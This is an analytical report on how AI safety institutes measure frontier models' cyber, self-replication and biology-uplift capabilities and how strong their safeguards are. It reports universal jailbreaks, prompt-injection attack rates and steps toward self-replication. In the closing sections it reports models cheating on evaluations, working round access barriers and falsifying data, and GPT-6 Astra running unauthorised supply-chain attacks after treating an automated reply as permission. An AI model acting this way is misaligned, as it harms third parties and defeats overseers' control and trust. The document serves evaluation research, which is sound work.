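The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it extrapolates beyond the longest task in the suite. In May, AISI had said that success rates without the cap were too high for it to calculate horizons. The later work used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme curves and so can give an estimate when an ordinary fit fails. But with data this sparse, the penalty meaningfully affects the estimate. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

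Longer tasks take more tokens, which explains the direction. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a person would need. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time. Hour-long tasks took millions of tokens, and by the same pattern a week of work would take billions. A cap of 2.5 million tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and testers record failures that may only mean the model ran out of tokens.

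The fullest study is by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models the same simple software tools and between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks outside cyber, and added existing data from two cyber tests. The benefit varied enormously:

| Test | Increase in budget | Average gain, or whether scores were still rising |
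|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million tokens | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Up to 50 million | Still rising at the limit for all ten models |
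| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | Up to 100 million | Still rising at the limit for three of five models |

Testers already give the software benchmark a generous budget, which is the only reason its result looks discouraging. On the medical test, 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. If so, small budgets distort cyber scores more than scores on written biology questions, although the study had no separate biology test.

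The design also makes the models look slightly more capable than they are. McFadyen and colleagues let them submit answers repeatedly and counted an attempt as a success if any submission was right. In all the cyber attempts and half of the others, the model learned whether it had succeeded. A bigger budget raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. The feedback is fairly realistic for hacking, because intruders usually know whether they have got in.

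Better tools can partly substitute for a larger token budget. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one model, which raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a basic version needed. Readers therefore learn little from a token budget unless the testers also describe the tools.

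Attackers can afford large token budgets too. AISI put the price of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The institute now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define the smallest informative one by checking whether a model can still complete harder tasks when given more tokens.

### Long tasks and self-replication

AISI uses three groups of tasks in the autonomy track. The first tests basic skills that more dangerous abilities would depend on. The second consists of simplified pieces of AI research, because a model that is good at them might greatly speed up AI development. The third consists of simplified versions of the steps a model would need to take to copy itself to other machines.

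The institute's most general result is that in late 2023 the best models completed less than 5% of software work that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. Self-replication scores rose even faster. On 11 of the 20 tests in RepliBench, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time.

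AISI nevertheless thinks models are currently unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions. The tests are simplified and examine each step separately, but to escape, a model would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If there were four steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, its chance of completing all four in one try would be only 13%. The real chance could be higher, since a model might retry a failed step, or lower, since models did worse at the later steps of copying themselves to a new machine and staying there.

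That judgement is from December 2025 and covers models released up to that October. Cyber results since then, particularly for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, are a good reason to expect higher RepliBench scores today, but the institute hasn't published any for those models.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine its skills. The best known is "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and normally gets 100 million tokens. AISI has a second range, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

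Models improved quickly on these tests. In December 2025 AISI reported that on an earlier range, models could increasingly complete the easiest of the first three stages but rarely completed the other two. In AISI's April 2026 tests, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. A later version of the same model completed it twice as often and was the first to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs. The best result UK AISI and CAISI had reported by August was 7 out of 10, for a model they did not name.

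| Model | Completed runs of The Last Ones | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Best result reported by August 2026 | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

Ten runs leave a model's true success rate very uncertain, as the last column shows. If the true rate is p, the observed rate over n runs will usually be within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. The Wilson interval contains every value of p for which the observed rate falls within that distance. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is about 11% to 60%.

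The intervals for 3 and 6 successes overlap widely, so the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview may not have been better at this range. If the two checkpoints were equally good and completed nine of their 20 runs between them, chance would produce a gap this large about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence of an improvement, since no model had completed it before.

More runs would settle such questions. Testers would need about 40 runs of each model to have a good chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one. At the price AISI gives for Opus, that would cost less than $4,000 per model. Newer models may cost more, and staff have to check the runs, but a government institute could easily afford this for a result that might affect a release. AISI has since introduced optstop, a tool that adds runs where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are stable.

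The average number of steps completed, a form of partial credit, is more informative than the number of completed runs. UK AISI and CAISI found that the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, Kimi K3 averaged 17 and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. Kimi K3 completed the range once, about three months after Mythos Preview first did, but a headline about that success would have hidden that it was clearly a weaker attacker than the leading models.

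One success in ten still matters to an attacker who can keep trying. A model with a 10% chance of success per run has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent runs. At 30% per run, the chance is about 97%. Testers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts "pass@k". It is a fair measure of the danger if failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, which is true on the range but often isn't on a defended network.

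Pass rates also don't show how a model succeeded. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that two models with similar scores can differ in how often they do something disruptive or misreport their progress, and that software bugs can spoil agent tests. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to read the record of a run before treating the result as proof of skill.

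### From one benchmark to others like it

The Wilson interval covers only the random variation between repeated runs on one network. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish "benchmark accuracy", which is how well a model does on the particular items in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which is how well it would do on all the similar items the testers might have used instead.

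Generalized accuracy is always less certain than benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's items are themselves a sample. According to NIST's *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The Last Ones is a single item, so a thousand runs would measure very precisely how well a model attacks that network, but not how well it would attack a different company's. Testers need more ranges to measure that, and AISI had only two when it published these results.

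The institute's error bars are better founded for its short tasks. For its Trends Report, AISI ran each task ten times, calculated the model's success rate on each task, and divided the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks. NIST finds that this formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but makes them too wide for benchmark accuracy. AISI's error bars therefore suit readers who want to know how the model performs on similar tasks in general.

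Keller and colleagues recommend a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. Its simplest form assumes that the log odds of an AI model getting an item right equal the AI model's ability minus the item's difficulty, and that the difficulties follow a bell curve. Testers estimate the abilities and difficulties together. When Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 AI models and three question sets, they got narrower intervals than with the simple formula. The method requires more assumptions about the data, but testers can check some of them.

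CAISI uses a related technique, item response theory, to combine several cyber benchmarks into one scale. A 400-point increase on that scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a 50% chance becomes 91%. UK AISI and CAISI had results for Kimi K3 from only one of the benchmarks, so its score was less certain than those of other models.

In its statistical analysis, NIST also found only a weak relationship on GPQA Diamond between the question writers' difficulty labels and how hard the questions were for models. This may be a problem for time horizons, which assume that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. The GPQA labels were opinions, not timings, so the finding doesn't refute that assumption. But AISI itself says that AI struggles with some tasks people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard.

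NIST's advice on running the tests is in a separate document, AI 800-2, which CAISI released as a draft in January 2026. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers choosing a benchmark to suit the evaluation's aim, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and CAISI accepted comments on them until the end of March. CAISI says automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation but are particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short.

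International guidance is less detailed on agent tests, the kind that matter most in cyber. The International Network's best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), excludes them on the grounds that they raise extra questions about reliability, tools and the isolated environments in which agents work. It refers readers to AI 800-2 and other guides.

### How far open-weight models lag

AISI also uses cyber tests to estimate how soon dangerous abilities will reach open-weight models. It finds the closed model whose scores an open-weight model matches and counts the months between their releases. In July 2026 it put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

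The two ends of the range come from different tests. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. On the cyber ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The difference between tests was larger for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even at release.

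AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. But the ranges are closer to a real attack than the short tasks are, so anyone planning defences shouldn't assume that an open-weight model that scores well on short tasks can also sustain a long intrusion. They could also rate open-weight models too low, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from them and probably underestimated them slightly.

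Open-weight models can be far cheaper to run. The 100-million-token run that cost $85 with Opus cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, which partly makes up for its lower success rate on easier targets.

The estimate of four to seven months describes only the past. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and AISI says the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

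### Defenders, human users and harder tasks

According to UK AISI and CAISI, The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, doesn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and contains a path that its designers put there for the attacker to find. They therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks when someone tells it to and gives it initial access.

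Defenders might make a considerable difference. *AgentCyberRange*, an independent set of simulated networks and web applications, includes some host defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that models sometimes got past these defences but left warning signals, struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in, and varied a lot from run to run. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the British National Cyber Security Centre also considered current models' attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect. However, the centre published that view on 30 March 2026, shortly before Mythos Preview completed the range. Alarms also help only organisations that have someone monitoring them, which many small firms lack.

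These tests also leave out the human user, who might get a stalled run moving again or misdirect the model. Only studies with people can show which effect is larger.

Finally, a test cannot measure ability beyond its hardest task. The leading models complete the longest of AISI's short tasks almost every time and get through most of The Last Ones. AISI said in May 2026 that it was building new ranges and adding active defences to its tests. It has since compared a new range with an existing one in 122 runs of seven models. This was the exercise in which its agents acted against real people and organisations.

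## Trials with human participants

A model's own test score is a poor guide to how much the model helps a person. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Novices using models scored 28% on it in a Scale AI study, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices had older models, which probably explains part of the gap. But people also ask the wrong questions, overlook good advice and believe bad advice, and testers can measure the effect of these mistakes only in trials with people.

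### Why uplift needs a comparison group

Suppose 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help. Without it, perhaps none would have succeeded, or perhaps all 30 would have found what they needed with a search engine. To find out, testers need a randomised controlled trial, in which they randomly assign people either to use the model or to attempt the same task without it. The assignment must be random because people who choose to use a model may be keener or more skilled than those who don't. The comparison group normally keeps its internet access.

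If p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ is the rate without it (the base rate), there are two simple ways to express the uplift:

absolute uplift = p₁ − p₀

relative uplift = p₁ / p₀

Success rates that rise from 2% to 4% and from 40% to 80% have both doubled, but the absolute uplift is 2 percentage points in the first case and 40 in the second. Absolute uplift is more useful for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes.

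The ratio is also unstable when the base rate is small. Suppose each group has 100 people, and four succeed with the model and two without it, so the ratio is 2. One more success in the comparison group would lower the ratio to 1.3, and one fewer would raise it to 4. The absolute uplift would only vary between 1 and 3 percentage points.

Many studies report an odds ratio instead. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the odds ratio is the odds with the model divided by the odds without it. The odds ratio is close to the relative uplift when success is rare, but can be much larger when success is common. For example, going from 40% to 80% doubles the success rate but multiplies the odds by six.

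### The eight-week laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in biology. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques, and most were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, so not all were new to the subject.

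All participants took a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The model group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They got objectives but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

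The trial had five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence: handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three middle tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift | P value |
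|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.5 points | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | +17.2 points | 1.28 | 0.025 |

Only four people in the model group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models making success much less likely or more than doubling it. The cell results look better, but the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the added chance of a false positive. The significant result also excludes 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

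Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that using AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Under their model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome would have been.

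The model group also got further through the tasks. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They succeeded in growing cells about six days earlier on average. Partial progress matters because a person who reaches the last step after eight weeks might succeed with a few more weeks.

Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. They think benchmarks may overstate how useful models are to untrained people, and that their trial may understate what more proficient users could do. They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate of risk.

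The participants' behaviour supports both points. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. During the trial, the people using models came to find them less helpful, while those without models increasingly believed that models would have helped.

### How likely the trial was to detect a doubling

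The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Take the internet group's 6.6% as the base rate and suppose that models truly doubled it to 13.2%. The standard error of the difference between the groups is:

SE = √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁)

SE = √(0.066 × 0.934/76 + 0.132 × 0.868/77) ≈ 0.048

This is 4.8 percentage points. The researchers used a one-sided test at the 5% level, which requires an observed difference of about 1.645 × 4.8 = 7.9 points. The true difference would be only 6.6 points, so the trial would have about a 39% chance of reaching significance.

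Even this figure is too high, because the approximation works poorly with so few successes. Hong and colleagues used the stricter Fisher's exact test, and repeating the calculation with it gives a power of about 29%. They put the power at 36% for a doubling of the odds, which is a slightly smaller effect, and 73% for a tripling. The trial would therefore probably have missed a true doubling, and it would have needed around 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting one.

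The researchers had planned a stronger test. Based on their pilot simulations, they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, and about 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect a gap that wide. Outside experts and skilled forecasters also overestimated how many would finish, predicting 12% and 27%.

### Other trials in biology

UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for recovering a virus. AISI reports that the odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for people using frontier models as for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is strong evidence that models help with the written part of the work. The size of the benefit is harder to judge because AISI gives only the odds ratio, not each group's success rate. If 10% of the internet group succeeded, the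 model group's rate would be about 34%, but if 40% did, it would be about 76%.

The institute has also run laboratory studies. It says that novices with a model can succeed at hard tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but it gives no figures. The second finding doesn't show that the model caused the success, since determined people may ask more questions and also work harder. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the cell task and did not find it.

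The Scale AI study in which novices took the virology test, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), covered a range of computer-based biology tasks. It compared novices who were given several models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, with novices who had none. Accuracy was about 5% without the models and about 17% with them. The headline figure was an odds ratio of 4.16, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical essay on the study, objects that this multiplier stops sounding impressive once one sees how low both rates are. Accuracy itself also rose only about 3.4-fold. Still, a gain of about 12 percentage points is substantial, and the interval lies well above 1.

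*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tested real laboratory work on a much smaller scale. Ten people with no laboratory experience attempted a common but complex procedure, some with only the internet and others with ChatGPT o1 as well. The groups were too small for a statistically significant result. The researchers found the pilot more useful for observing how people and models work together, and they identified points where controls might limit misuse without blocking legitimate work.

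Developers also run trials. Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models describes a controlled trial of how much AI helped people with acquiring and planning biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consider such tests valuable but think their value may be limited if outsiders can't examine the methods. A company may have good reasons to keep the tasks secret, but readers still need to know who took part, what the comparison group could use and how the company graded the answers.

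These results are fairly consistent. Models clearly helped novices with written and computer-based tasks, but the evidence that they helped with physical work is weaker.

### Why cyber has so few trials

Randomised trials of whether AI helps people carry out cyberattacks are rare. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one that UK AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, ranging from novices to people with technical backgrounds, attempted three simulated attacks, each with several stages. Half had AI tools, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half had none.

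Most differences in attack completion were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the early questions, an effect Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. AI may have given them enough basic skill or motivation to keep going.

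The models' safeguards make these results harder to interpret. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore measured help from models that sometimes refused, whereas the laboratory trial in biology used models with their classifiers off. An attacker who can get past the refusals might benefit more than these participants.

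Controlled studies of defensive work are somewhat easier to find. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), each participant repaired two pieces of vulnerable software with a model and two without, so the researchers could compare the same person's work under both conditions. They also ran hidden tests to catch repairs that only appeared to work. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reports that people got better at detecting intrusions when they worked with a model. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) covers reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), which is useful to both attackers and defenders. Novices with AI understood the code as well as experts did, but false alarms made AI a poor tool for finding vulnerabilities.

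Competitions have more participants than trials, but their comparisons are weaker. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams gained considerably but less skilled ones did worse, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). In RAND's estimates, by contrast, novices gained more. The competition wasn't a randomised trial, so teams that used agents may differ from the rest in ways that affected their scores.

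Cyber evaluators mostly test models without human participants because it is far easier, and because a model can carry out much of an attack itself. In biology, someone still has to handle the cells, whereas the user of a cyber agent may only need to install it and describe the goal. The agent's performance alone can therefore be a reasonable estimate of what a novice could do with it.

In a later RAND paper, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts without meaningful cyber knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck. This is strong evidence that the earlier null result doesn't apply to people who can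 get an agent running, although it was not a second trial, since no novices took part and there was no comparison group.

### What a null result means

The main argument for reassurance is that most novices in the biology trial failed despite favourable conditions. They had a working laboratory, a stock of materials, clear objectives and models without classifiers. A real attacker would have to arrange most of that alone. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body for AI developers, notes that uplift studies remove some of the obstacles malicious actors face. Even so, 73 of the 77 people with models failed to complete the core tasks. Their models had done well on biology benchmarks, so a government that relied on those scores would have expected far more successes. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims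 only "some confidence" that there was no large effect, a claim the data support.

One argument against relying on a negative result is that the trial had too few participants. It had only a 29% chance of detecting a doubling, so it can't rule one out, and a doubling could matter a great deal if many people tried. The Frontier Model Forum itself advises caution with negative results, since noise or the design of the experiment can hide a real effect. Attackers may also be more determined than paid volunteers and have longer than eight weeks.

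Novices may also be the wrong group to worry about. Commenters on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested recruiting PhD students or postdoctoral researchers. Although these researchers would need less help than novices, they could spot bad advice and ask better questions, so a model might help them more.

The age of the models is the bigger problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. For the DNA task, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong fragments and the wrong method, while a 2026 model got both right. So the novices failed partly because of bad advice, which developers have since reduced, and not only because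 they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing.

Another SecureBio paper, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor defence. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence of tasks, so success at one task doesn't show that novices can combine the basic skills.

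The critics are right about newer models, but they haven't shown that novices would now succeed. Better advice removes one cause of failure, and nobody has yet published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The null result is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is weak evidence on whether they doubled a small success rate, and weaker still on the effect of current models.

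### Cost, ethics and delay

Participants spent roughly 22,600 hours in the biology trial, based on average attendance, and were paid by the hour. The trial also needed a laboratory, supplies, blinded assessors and staff to supervise safety. Raising its statistical power to 80% would have required more than three times as many participants. The Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund the trial, calls such studies extremely resource intensive and doubts that developers could or should run them for every model.

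Ethics limits how realistic the tasks can be. Researchers can't ask novices to make a dangerous pathogen, so they use harmless substitutes and have to argue that the skills are similar. Hong and colleagues kept the tasks biologically separate, so that participants never carried out one continuous workflow. An ethics board had to approve the study, and an advisory board assessed the risks of publishing it. These precautions are necessary, but they leave some doubt about whether the results would hold for a real attempt.

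Delay is the hardest limit to overcome if a trial's results are to affect a release. The large biology trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its results came out on 18 February 2026. The models available to participants changed during the trial, with GPT-5 added about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. RAND finished its cyber trial in January 2026 and published the results in late May, after its researchers had seen newer agents solve the challenges in April.

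Targeted tests of a dangerous skill take a few days to a couple of weeks, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A developer about to release a model can wait that long, but can hardly wait for an eight-week trial and months of analysis. The forum suggests running human trials periodically to assess overall risk, and using the results to decide which scores on faster tests should cause concern.

The link between a test score and what a novice can achieve may change as models and their tools improve, but old trials can still help. Testers can ask a new model the same questions that past participants asked and check whether its advice is now correct, which takes days and needs no new recruits. A large improvement in the advice is a good reason to pay for another trial and to strengthen safeguards before the results arrive.

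## Tests of safeguards and of unauthorised behaviour

Evaluators run separate tests of whether a model's safeguards hold and how it behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm, because capability scores measure neither.

### Expert hours as a measure of safeguards

Developers usually protect a model in layers. They train it to refuse harmful requests, run separate programs that check its output, and may ban users who keep making such requests. AISI measures the strength of these protections by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests. To count, the attack must produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

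In its Trends Report, AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert got round the first system's protections against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Getting round the second system's protections took more than seven hours and a new attack, about 40 times as much effort. The ratio is rough because it comes from only two systems, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

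AISI has nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Good safeguards mostly delay the first attacker, who can then share the jailbreak. Until the developer fixes the weakness, other users may need only minutes to exploit it. Automation could also shorten the first attack. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The number of expert hours needed to find a jailbreak therefore means little without a date and a description of the attacker's tools.

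Protection varies by subject. AISI found jailbreaks much more easily outside biological misuse, and suggests that a topic with few innocent uses is easier to block without obstructing legitimate users. Hacking has many innocent uses, since defenders need the same skills. More capable models aren't reliably harder to attack. In AISI's comparison, models' scores on science questions accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The developer's effort seems to matter far more.

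Testers can also measure safeguards by pass@k, here the chance that at least one of k attacks succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies it to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The security company Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's own automated attacks, but the figure for repeated attempts is more realistic.

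### Why safeguards on downloadable models count for less

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American reference models, though it answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models tested. Its answers also contained more of the requested detail than the American models' answers. CAISI didn't check the answers for accuracy, so the more detailed ones weren't necessarily more dangerous.

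The American models ran with the protections the public gets, including classifiers where the developer had configured them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, so the test left out any extra filters on Z.ai's service. This was a fair comparison for misuse, since an attacker could download the weights too.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits without overtly malicious wording. Its refusals seem to have depended more on a request's wording than on what the help could be used for. A benchmark with only openly malicious requests would have missed this.

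Even a perfect refusal score would be weak reassurance for an open-weight model. Anyone with the weights can easily remove the trained refusals and run the model without the monitoring programs, and the developer can't fix copies that others have already downloaded. CAISI tested only what users can get the model to do by prompting it, so its results are a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse.

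Developers could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by removing it from the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this was effective and selective for open-weight protein models, but might not last if someone trained the model further. This matters because open weights allow further training.

Safeguards on closed models can still give defenders time to prepare, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". In cyber, open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, which gives a rough idea of the buffer's length. After that, an attacker may be able to get similar abilities from an open-weight model, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

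### GPT-6 Astra in simulated attacks

A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people rely on, so that they install the attacker's code. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had completed such an attack, without authorisation, in 29.2% of simulated runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

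AISI tested Astra before its release, with the classifiers that block cyberattacks switched off. Other language models simulated the whole environment by producing the responses to Astra's commands, so Astra could not reach any real system. AISI gave it a difficult cyber challenge, made it appear that earlier attempts had failed, and left what looked like incidental access to the internet. Real cases of models attacking open-source projects inspired the scenario.

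The 29.2% rate doesn't predict how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use, because few customers give a model an almost impossible hacking task and the public version has safeguards designed to block this behaviour. The rate also doesn't cover other kinds of misconduct. In a separate AISI test, Astra never sabotaged AI safety research. OpenAI soon had a newer model, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had been tested by December.

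The results depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. An earlier AISI count, which OpenAI published on 3 September, found the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Chance can't explain a drop that large in samples of that size. Even 0.4% matters to a company that runs agents constantly, since it would mean about four attacks in 1,000 similar runs. The September rate of 29.2% is more than twice the earlier 12%, presumably because AISI changed the scenarios, the counting or both.

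Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Some of these attacks might not have happened if a human supervisor had been there to answer properly.

The main uncertainty is whether Astra attacked because it thought the environment was simulated. It often considered that possibility in its reasoning and sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real systems. But in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting. A model that is careless in simulations is safe only if it can reliably tell when it's in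 one. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that acted against real people during its own tests, which is a reason not to dismiss the simulated attacks.

### Opposite results from different tests

OpenAI concluded from its own tests that Astra was better aligned than Sol, meaning it kept more closely to what people wanted and allowed. AISI's simulations suggest that Astra was less aligned than Sol. The table also includes a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that had access to the model for three days.

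| Unwanted behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a supply-chain attack in a simulation | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacking an off-limits service during a very hard hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Working round a warning or access barrier in office tasks | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
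| Falsifying data labels in simulated research | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |

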